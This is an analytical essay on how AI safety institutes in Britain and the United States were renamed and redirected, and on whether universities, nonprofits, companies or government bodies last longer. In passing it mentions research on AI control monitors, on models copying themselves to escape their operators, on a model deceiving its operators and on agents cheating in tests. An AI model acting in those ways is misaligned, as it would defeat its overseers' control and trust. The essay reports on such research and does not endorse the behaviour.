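A Conservative government created the British institute, which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Labour took office in July 2024, and on 14 February 2025 its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed the institute's name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute.

The government announced that the institute would focus on serious security risks, such as AI systems that help people make chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse together with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

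Research on catastrophic risk stayed, and the best source on this is Geoffrey Irving, who was research director and then chief scientist. Irving wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that he had led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind and moved to government because coordination on AI was important and short of resources. In May 2026 he announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons, to return to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a nonprofit for alignment research. He is now at Resolution, a nonprofit that MIRI's former theorists also joined.

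Irving first spent about 80 percent of his advisory time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. By the end he spent 20 percent on alignment and the rest advising most of the institute's research teams, chiefly on catastrophic risk. The institute had also started working on AI control. No developer had control measures when that work began, so the institute's researchers simulated defences and then attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since started using control monitors.

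He wrote that friction with the rest of government had in many ways decreased, because officials give more freedom to a team that produces results. He also said he had been wrong to think that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies. He now believes that companies pursue a fairly narrow set of strategies and that independent groups might find the ones that work. He thinks the institute's work is sometimes good because it is part of the government, and sometimes because it is an independent research group full of talented people.

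The departing scientist has reason to be kind, since he is staying on as an adviser and looking for a successor. But the renaming was 15 months old by then, and if he had seen it push out research on catastrophic risk, he would have had little reason to recommend the job to others. The one hint of trouble is his remark that the range of useful things governments could do about AI had seemed to shrink after he joined, but had recently grown enormously. He didn't say what caused either change.

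According to ABC News, the British institute also has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, which implies roughly $80 million a year. The 2025 count of the field listed about 50 staff at the institute, or $1.6 million per person. That figure is high partly because some of the money pays for computing and grants to outside researchers, but the count was probably also too low.

### Three names in the United States

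Paul Christiano was among the first senior staff of NIST's US AI Safety Institute. According to the EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute*, the institute started with $10 million and signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Its budget is about the same now as when it opened, although the models it tests can do far more.

The US AI Safety Institute expected changes once Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. That May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that an early draft of the announcement renaming it left its responsibilities largely unchanged. The final version went further. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name.

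Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. He also said the center would make sure commercial systems stayed secure. A week earlier, he had described a place where people could find out whether a model was safe, and said the government would not regulate it, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

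Under its new mission, the center became the AI industry's main point of contact in the government. It would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models, but it was to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Irving describes a spectrum from risks already present to ones that have yet to appear, and thinks governments should work on both. The risk that a future model will deceive its operators is hard to demonstrate in advance, so an official who wanted to stop research on it could cite the word "demonstrable".

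The center was also assigned to assess foreign adversaries' AI systems, including possible back doors, and to track international competition, work that had little to do with making American models safer. The old institute had helped set up an international network of national safety institutes, while the new center had to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

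Some supporters of the old institute were relieved. MacKenzie wrote in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a piece for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, that the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name. That was a fair description of the testing work, but the group wanted the center to survive, so it also had reason to stress continuity.

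The center got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump signed The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) in September 2026. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order directed all agencies to replace "AI" with "SI", and that some still haven't. Most researchers use "superintelligence" for a system that surpasses people at nearly everything, so the new name describes the center's work less accurately than either of the old ones.

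### Directors and lines of command

The center had two directors in 2026 and lost both by late July. The administration hired Collin Burns in April and removed him within days. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had discovered Burns used to work for Anthropic. The government was then in a legal fight with Anthropic over the company's refusal to allow certain military uses of its models.

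The timing makes the dispute with Anthropic a likelier reason than concern about Burns's job at a company whose models the center tests. That concern is reasonable, but Burns's public profile listed the job, and an ordinary conflict-of-interest check would have found it before the appointment. The two reasons could easily have reinforced each other.

Chris Fall took over and resigned on 20 July, after about three months. Quartz (2026) reported that the Commerce Department gave no reason and promised to name a new director in the coming weeks. In the meantime, Arvind Raman, who had been sworn in as director of NIST on 30 June (ANSI, *Movers and Shakers*, 2026), became the center's acting director. In November, ABC News reported that the head of NIST was still acting director and that staff had left the center, without giving a number.

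Raman may not have the most influence over the center. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, around the time Burns and Fall were appointed, Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center. If so, Fall shared control from the start, which may help explain his short stay, although he has not said so.

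The administration has also given some of the center's work to the National Security Agency. An executive order of 2 June 2026 authorizes the agency to decide when a model is powerful enough to need review, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The agency also sets up the process for developers to voluntarily submit such models before release. CAISI's mission covers only unclassified testing, so the most sensitive results may now go to an intelligence agency that seldom publishes.

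### What they published before and after

An institute's publications are a better guide to what it does than its name is, but they leave out confidential tests, which may be most of the work at either institute.

| Institute | Before its first renaming | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| British | Tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release; free software for running such tests; work on safety cases | Tests of whether models can copy themselves; research on AI control and alignment; tests of Anthropic's Mythos; a report on trends in frontier AI |
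| American | Tests of the same two models, jointly with the British; draft guidance on preventing misuse | Assessments of several Chinese models; guidance on the statistics of testing; research on how AI agents cheat in tests; draft guidance on measuring uplift |

The British list shows little sign of a new task. It includes models copying themselves to other computers, which a model might do if it escaped its operators' control and which is unlikely to be studied mainly to stop fraud. In July 2025, five months after the renaming, the institute also launched a fund for outside research on alignment. The word "security" seems to have been easier for ministers to defend, while most of the research stayed the same. The institute did drop its work on bias, but that had been one subject among many.

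The American institute also kept its technical subjects. Since the first renaming, NIST has listed joint work with the British institute and guidance on analysing test results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on a draft until 22 February 2027. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains by using an AI system, for instance to make a dangerous virus. Measuring it is as much a safety question as the old institute's work was.

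The second renaming barely changed the center's mission. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the June 2025 mission almost word for word, as SSTI's copy and ETCentric's extract confirm. "AI" has become "SI", one NIST laboratory is no longer named, and two of the tasks now share a line. The center's staff presumably continued the same work.

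The bigger change is in which models' results reach the public. Before the first renaming, the institute reported on American models. The 2026 assessments on NIST's pages cover DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, both Chinese. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had ordered the center to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 about a week after the Journal's report, and the center still published its assessment of the model, so the pause seems not to have applied to Chinese models.

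The center has continued to publish guidance, so some press accounts have overstated its silence. The uplift draft, for example, appeared two weeks after ABC News wrote that the center had stopped publishing its research. But it has stopped publishing the reports an American customer would most want to read. Keeping test results from the public changes the task of a body that exists to test models more than either renaming did, and the administration never announced the change. Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter asking Kratsios and Cairncross about the reported order.

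### The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, is not a safety organization, but it is a useful comparison because it is legally a charity with its own trustees. Founded in 2015, it still relies heavily on public money. It had worked on health and the environment as well as defence.

In July 2025 the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to the leaders of the Alan Turing Institute and told them to make defence and security their main focus. BBC's *Head of UK's Turing AI Institute resigns after funding threat* reports that he suggested changing the leadership team to suit the new focus and made further government investment depend on the institute carrying out his vision. Britain had just promised to raise defence spending to 5 percent of national income by 2035, and ministers wanted AI to be part of that.

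Jean Innes, chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute, announced on 4 September that she would step down. Electronic Specifier's *CEO of Alan Turing Institute steps down amid strategic shift* reports that the board wanted her successor to deepen the institute's work with defence and security partners. The institute had written its strategy to satisfy Kyle, but he moved to another ministry the day after Innes's announcement and no longer had any say over its funding.

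Her staff had been unhappy for longer than the minister had. At the end of 2024, 93 of them signed a letter saying that they had no confidence in the leadership. In August 2025 staff complained to the Charity Commission about misuse of public funds and a toxic culture. One employee told Times Higher Education's *UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* that her resignation alone would not fix the institute, because some board members and senior managers had been there for years before her. Kyle's letter probably decided whether she would stay, which staff had already called into question.

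Kyle had no power to order any of this. He didn't own the institute, employ its staff or appoint himself to its board. Formally, the turn to defence was a pivot that the trustees made under pressure from their main funder, so the institute's position was closer to that of a nonprofit that depends on Coefficient Giving than to that of the AI Security Institute. The trustees were legally free to refuse and look for other money, but this would have been very difficult because few charities of that size could replace a government's support within a year or two.

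### Are governments entitled to do this?

The obvious reply to these complaints is that elected governments are supposed to decide what public bodies do. Voters pay for the institutes and can remove the ministers who direct them, but not a chief scientist. The original safety task was also a political choice, made by Rishi Sunak's government in Britain and Joe Biden's administration in the United States, so researchers who welcomed it can hardly object in principle when a different government chooses something else. Kyle and Lutnick also announced their changes openly, unlike a company that drifts from its mission.

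I find this convincing about subjects and much less so about results.

 

Voters can judge a minister's choice of what to test only if they can see the results. An administration that withholds reports on American models weakens its claim to democratic authority, because voters lose the evidence they need to hold it accountable. The Associated Press compares the center with the American agency that crash-tests cars. That agency publishes its results, so buyers can look them up even if a carmaker's friends in government influence the next year's standards.

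The June order came amid worry that people would use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a detailed account of how a model helped a tester could also help an attacker. That risk justifies removing the dangerous details, but not withholding the conclusion about whether a model is safe enough to release. Secrecy on these grounds is also hard to reconcile with publishing assessments of Chinese models that anyone can download.

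People also disagree about moving the center closer to the White House. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department made the move necessary, and some outsiders think it could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists would prefer nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts. The center's budget is $10 million, so the possibility of more money matters, but an office that reports to the president's advisers will find it harder to publish results that embarrass them.

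Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for a law to make the center a permanent part of NIST. Such a law would stop a future commerce secretary from abolishing the center with an announcement. It wouldn't have prevented the order of June 2026 unless it also required the center to publish its findings on every model it tests, except details that would help an attacker.

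## Does any organizational form last longer?

People often conclude from the closure of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that AI safety research does not belong in universities. The headline of The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*, for example, includes the claim that the institute "couldn't survive academia".

The argument for independent nonprofits starts with Oxford closing a productive institute that still had money. Other universities have similar hiring rules and committees, so sooner or later they will do the same. An independent nonprofit has no host that can close it, so researchers would be safer in one.

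Some later events seem to support this. When FHI closed, a reader of *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* suggested that the Global Priorities Institute was now the closest thing to it at Oxford. The Global Priorities Institute closed 15 months later. Universities also close interdisciplinary institutes that have nothing to do with AI. Times Higher Education's *UCL axes 'utopian' Institute of Advanced Studies* describes the closure of a London institute that had run for about ten years and had 12 research clusters.

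So a university can end an institute, but the lesson holds only if universities usually do this and nonprofits last longer.

### Cambridge and Berkeley

Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk began in 2012 with help from Oxford. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran the Future of Humanity Institute's administration, did much of the work to set it up and became its first executive director. Sandberg describes the two institutes as siblings with the same core concern.

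In 2019 the centre expected all of its existing grants to end by mid-2024, but it found more money and still operates. It has had several leaders, while the Future of Humanity Institute had one director in 19 years. Catherine Rhodes was in charge in 2019. The Future of Life Institute's support allowed the centre to offer its next director a full five-year post, and Matthew Connelly was to start in July 2023, according to *University of Cambridge*, the institute's record of a $1 million grant. S.M. Amadae, a political scientist from Helsinki, became director in March 2025, only 20 months into the five-year post, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*.

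In November 2023 Cambridge also launched an institute that contains the centre and two others, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *About*. One of the others is the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies the nature, ethics and effects of AI. It started with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, and had partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*.

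The new institute's master's and doctoral degrees probably protect its centres from closure, because a university that closes a degree program still has students to look after and loses their fees. The Future of Humanity Institute paid for doctoral scholarships, but its scholars took degrees in law, zoology, engineering and other subjects elsewhere in Oxford.

The Cambridge centres are weaker evidence about AI safety in particular. Much of the Leverhulme Centre's work has concerned present-day AI. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk has always covered many dangers, and Amadae's research is on nuclear war, climate change and AI's effect on governments. In May 2026 the centre helped launch an open course on nuclear weapons, according to the University of Cambridge's *Articles about 'S.M Amadae'*. None of this is mission drift, but a donor who cares only about AI and counts the centres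 as survivors would be counting this work too.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, is a closer comparison because it does technical research on AI safety. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, founded it in 2016 with a grant of about $5.6 million over five years (Open Philanthropy, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*). That grant should have run out around 2021, but the center planned to bring about 250 people to its tenth annual workshop in June 2026. The call for posters (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2026) still listed founding subjects such as provably beneficial AI and assistance games, in which a machine learns what a person wants while helping them. It also listed newer subjects, such as safeguards for language models.

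The Berkeley center fits into its university much more easily than the Oxford institute did. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) places it inside the Berkeley AI Research Lab and says that gifts from independent donors support it. A computer science lab is used to appointing computer scientists and judging their papers, while Oxford's philosophers had to process applications from engineers and biologists. The center's weak point is probably its dependence on Russell, who has directed it from the start. Nobody knows whether Berkeley would keep it after he retires.

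These centres refute the claim that universities usually close such institutes, but they don't show that universities are safe hosts. Cambridge and Berkeley have each had good relations with their centres for at least ten years, though Oxford also tolerated the Future of Humanity Institute for its first fifteen years.

### The liability of newness

New organizations of every kind often fail. In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe called this the "liability of newness". A new organization has no long-standing supporters or customers, and its members have to learn unfamiliar jobs, invent procedures and rely on colleagues they hardly know. Older organizations have solved these problems, so a smaller share of them fail each year.

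Later researchers found that the risk of closure sometimes peaks after a few years rather than at the start, because new organizations can survive for a while on their founders' money and goodwill. AI safety groups fit this pattern well. A group with a three-year founding grant is unlikely to close in its first year, and the risk is greater when a funder decides whether its results justify a second grant.

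Roughly half of new American businesses survive five years, and about a third survive ten. Figures for nonprofits are less reliable because official filings can mislead, as Searing found. Businesses are an imperfect substitute because they can earn money from sales, but their figures give a sense of scale.

If half of all new businesses reach year five and a third reach year ten, a business that has already lasted five years has about a two-thirds chance of lasting five more. Over seven years the chance is:

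(2/3)^(7/5) ≈ 0.57

Out of 14 five-year-old businesses, about eight would still exist seven years later and six would not.

### Fourteen organizations, seven years later

At the end of 2019 a donor published a review of 18 organizations in the field to help others decide where to give. The count below leaves out a volunteer-run training camp, a body that supported other groups, and two research groups for which the review discussed no safety research from that year. All four may well still operate, so leaving them out could make the field look more fragile than it is.

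| Organization | Form in 2019 | Founded | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Nonprofit | 2000 | Changed agenda |
| Future of Humanity Institute | University institute | 2005 | Closed in 2024 |
| DeepMind | Company | 2010 | Continues, as part of Google |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | Nonprofit | 2011 | Not classified |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | University institute | 2012 | Continues |
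| Future of Life Institute | Nonprofit | 2014 | Continues |
| AI Impacts | Nonprofit project, based at MIRI | 2014 | Not classified |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | University institute | 2015 | Continues |
| OpenAI | Company | 2015 | Changed |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | University institute | 2016 | Continues |
| AI Pulse, at the law school of the University of California, Los Angeles | University program | 2017 | Not classified |
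| Global Priorities Institute | University institute | 2018 | Closed in 2025 |
| Ought | Nonprofit | 2018 | Split; its product became a company |
| Median Group | Nonprofit | 2018 | Not classified |

Five organizations still have the same name and broadly the same agenda, two have changed, one has split and two have closed. OpenAI is a borderline case because it still builds advanced AI, as it did in 2019, but has given up its limits on profit and repeatedly reorganized its safety research.

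The count records no outcome for four small groups, because a group of one or two people can go quiet for a year without closing. A group can also lose most of the people who did its earlier work without anyone announcing a closure. In 2024, for example, the website of AI Impacts, which studied when powerful AI might arrive, listed 18 past contributors and still invited donations. One of the 18, Harlan Stewart, is now head of outreach at MIRI.

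Between two and seven of the 14 organizations have therefore closed. Seven is the total if all four unclassified groups have closed and Ought counts as closed. About six would have closed at the rate for ordinary small firms, so these organizations look no more likely to close than such firms and may be less likely. Half of them were less than five years old in 2019, which makes the comparison with five-year-old businesses reasonable.

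None of the four youngest groups (the Global Priorities Institute, Ought, Median Group and AI Pulse) appears in the table as continuing, which fits the liability of newness. But the Future of Humanity Institute was the second-oldest organization on the list when it closed.

The possible closure counts for university institutes and nonprofits overlap too much to rank the two forms. The list has six of each. Among the university institutes, three continue, two have closed and one is unclassified, so two or three have closed. Among the nonprofits, only the Future of Life Institute continues unchanged, while MIRI changed its agenda, Ought split and three are unclassified, so between zero and four have closed.

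The two closures at Oxford also aren't independent, because both institutes belonged to the same faculty. Counted by university, the list has one with two closures, two with none, and one that can't be classified. That is too little evidence to reject universities as hosts.

Funding runway in 2019 did not predict closure either. The reviewer used each group's cash and pledged funding to estimate a runway of 2.2 years for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, 1.4 for MIRI, 1.2 for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, 0.8 for AI Impacts and 0.7 for Ought. Ought had the shortest runway but carried on for almost four more years before it moved its product into a company. The Future of Humanity Institute seemed to the reviewer to be shorter of talent than money. The Global Priorities Institute thought its runway meant little, because Oxford required it to have several years' funding for every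 employee. Money seemed to be the smallest worry for these two institutes, and they are the two that certainly closed.

The count also leaves out groups that failed before the end of 2019, which are the most likely to have left no trace. In addition, the reviewer chose groups with work to show, which favors survivors. A list of every AI safety group founded by 2019 would probably show more closures, most of them among tiny nonprofits that never published anything.

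Counting organizations by name also misses what happened to their staff. The Future of Humanity Institute counts as one closure, but its largest team, GovAI, had become an independent nonprofit in 2021. GovAI's *Team* page lists at least 20 people, and its executive director, Ben Garfinkel, was on the team when it began at Oxford in 2017. GovAI may now be the strongest example of a nonprofit outliving its former host, although it was protected by Oxford for its first four years, when new organizations are often weakest.

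### What each form is exposed to

No government institute appears in the count because the first ones opened in 2023. Including them, the four forms differ more in how they fail than in how often:

| Form | What can end or redirect it | Warning | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| University institute | The university stops hiring or lets contracts lapse; the leading professor leaves | Sometimes years of visible trouble, then a few months' notice | Papers, former staff and any team that left earlier; the university keeps the accounts |
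| Independent nonprofit | Funders decline to renew; a founder leaves; the board changes the agenda | As long as the runway | Papers and code; money and other assets that the board can pass to another charity |
| Company team | Management dissolves it or gives it other work | Little or none | Staff, who can join a rival; unpublished results stay with the company |
| Government institute | A new minister or government changes its task | Elections give a rough date, but an order can come at any time | Staff, software and published guidance; withheld results stay with the government |

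Advance warning helps an organization only if it can act on it. The staff of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had more than three years between the hiring freeze and the closure, far longer than the 30 days that the Center for AI Policy announced in its last appeal for money. But the institute could not use the funds it already had to replace its staff, while the Center for AI Policy could ask anyone for money and spend it as soon as it arrived.

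Company teams are the least secure, since a manager can disband one quickly, but their members may have the most secure careers because several rich companies compete to hire them. A researcher who wants steady work on one problem might reasonably choose a company, while a donor who wants an organization that will still be studying the problem in fifteen years should probably choose a university or a nonprofit.

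The choice between a university and a nonprofit depends on the work. A university suits research that needs doctoral students, academic respectability and a discipline that already exists on campus. A nonprofit suits a group that has to hire unusual people quickly or change its plans every year. Being part of a university helped the Future of Humanity Institute start in 2005, when it needed respectability, but held it back by 2018, when it needed to hire quickly.

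### Remedies and their costs

Reserves protect a nonprofit when a funder leaves, but they do much less for an institute whose host controls its spending. Reserves of more than a year's costs also put off some donors, who prefer to see money spent and think an organization that never has to ask for support can ignore its supporters.

This can go wrong when a charity and its donors disagree about how large a reserve is enough. Suppose a charity has $1 million and limits its spending to $500,000 a year because it insists on keeping two years' costs in hand. Its donors think one year is plenty, so they give nothing. A year later the charity has $500,000 left and cuts its spending to $250,000 to keep two years' costs in hand, and the donors hold back again. Each side's rule is sensible, but together the rules shrink the charity toward nothing. The charity and its donors can avoid this by agreeing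 on the size of the reserve in advance.

An endowment is a reserve large enough to pay an organization's costs from investment returns. The Future of Life Institute obtained one almost by accident. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who also gave to MIRI that year, gave it cryptocurrency then worth roughly $660 million. If the institute had invested all of that and spent 4 percent a year, a common rate for endowments, it would have had about $26 million a year indefinitely. The same calculation shows why few others can copy it. MIRI plans to spend about $8 million in 2026, so an endowment to cover that would need to be:

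$8 million ÷ 0.04 = $200 million

Spending the same $200 million over ten years would pay for $20 million of work a year, even without investment returns. People who expect superhuman AI within a decade have good reason to prefer this. An endowment makes sense for an organization whose work will be as useful in 2060 as it is now, and few safety researchers believe this about their own work.

An endowment also removes a check on mission drift, because the organization has no funder to object if its leaders turn to pet projects. Future of Life Institute's *Our people* lists five board members, all of them founders. They may run the organization well, but hardly anyone outside the board could correct them if they didn't. The gift has also strengthened other groups, including the centre at Cambridge whose director's post it helped to pay for.

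An organization depends less on its founder when several people share its direction, and the Cambridge centre shows that such an organization can continue under new leaders, though it may become a different place. Sandberg quotes a former member of the Future of Humanity Institute who thinks that the institute depended on a few rare people and a particular intellectual culture, and that an administrator who copied its structure would produce a cargo cult. If so, a successor to Bostrom could have preserved the institute's name more easily than its character.

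Institutes can also employ some people outside the university. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit, did this for university groups whose hosts made it difficult to do things like hire engineers and assistants. Its clients included the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The first has closed and the other two continue, so the help is probably useful but can't make up for a host that has stopped cooperating.

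A written agreement on exit terms would address the host's power more directly. It could set a notice period of twelve months, let the institute keep its name, website and data, and allow staff to negotiate with other departments. Most valuably, it would require the host to pass unspent grants to a successor charity if the funder agreed. A university has much more reason to accept such terms when it is about to receive a large grant than when a small institute is asking for a room, so the best time to ask Oxford would have been just before the £13.3 million grant in 2018.

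A funder could get a similar result without the university's agreement by paying in yearly instalments. If the host stopped hiring, the funder would keep the unpaid part and could offer it to a team that left. But instalments also let the funder stop paying early, so staff would depend somewhat less on their host but more on their donor. Sandberg concluded from the institute's experience that long-term money with few restrictions on topic is worth more than a large sum. A promise of funding over many years that the team could take with it would fit that advice better than a single payment or annual funding decisions.

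An organization can also set its own end date. It then has to make a case for continuing past that date, and it can hand over its work while it still has staff. But good people start looking for other jobs a year or two before the date. A research group with four years left can hardly take on a doctoral student, and one with two years left will avoid any problem that might take three. An end date suits a project with a finishing point, such as a book or a set of tests, much better than research of unpredictable length. For long research, setting a date for an outside review instead keeps most of the benefit with fewer drawbacks.

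### Can a closure be good?

Sandberg finds some consolation in the end of the Future of Humanity Institute because "we know FHI did not live past its time". He argues that organizations can lose their mission and become "self-perpetuating users of resources", leaving less room for new ones.

There is a good case for this view. Research on scientists' deaths found that newcomers brought fresh ideas to a subject after its dominant figure had gone, and an institute can dominate a subject too. The Future of Humanity Institute also made a practice of moving on to new topics. Its people helped to start the Cambridge centre and several nonprofits, and a group blog it launched in 2006 led to LessWrong. One commenter on the closure thought that a longer struggle with Oxford would have taken more time and energy from able people than the institute's work could have justified.

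The Global Priorities Institute also left much of its work in usable form when it closed. It lists five books by its staff, the last published that year, and its research agendas in three disciplines set out unanswered questions that other researchers can take up.

But Sandberg's remark would be true of any organization that closed early. If Oxford had shut the institute in its third year, it would not have outlived its time either, and the world would have lost *Superintelligence*. The remark doesn't address whether the institute closed too soon. Sandberg himself thinks it could have achieved far more. In its last years it had started programs on whether AI systems might have morally important experiences and on the limits of what a future civilization could do. He also admits that many of its successors have different goals and don't resemble it.

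Most of the good effects didn't require closure either, since a successful institute can start others and keep operating. The governance team left in 2021 while the rest of the institute was still working, and the Cambridge centre opened twelve years before the closure. The hiring freeze did send many junior researchers elsewhere, but two- and three-year contracts had always done that, and before the freeze the institute could replace those who left.

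It also matters who decides to close an organization. The playwrights of 13P, who knew best what was left to do, closed their own collective. At Oxford, a faculty with little interest in the institute's questions made the decision, and it did not publicly say that the work was complete. The decision could have been right by luck, but the faculty's reasons, as far as anyone knows, were structural and administrative.

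A better test is whether a new organization could do the same work as easily as the old one. If it could, little is lost when the old one closes. *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* contains an example. QURI, a small nonprofit that studied forecasting and estimation, had struggled to raise even modest sums, and two funds that might have supported it had closed quickly. When someone raised the idea of taking it over, a member replied that QURI had a simple brand, a small community that knew its history, no staff and hardly any intellectual property, so a newcomer might do just as well to start again.

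In 2019 the Future of Humanity Institute had about 40 researchers and support staff from a dozen disciplines, a large unspent grant, 14 years of shared work and the right to call itself part of Oxford. A new organization could not have assembled all that in a few years, however much money it had. Most of it was gone by April 2024, so the closure was a much smaller loss than the freeze had been.
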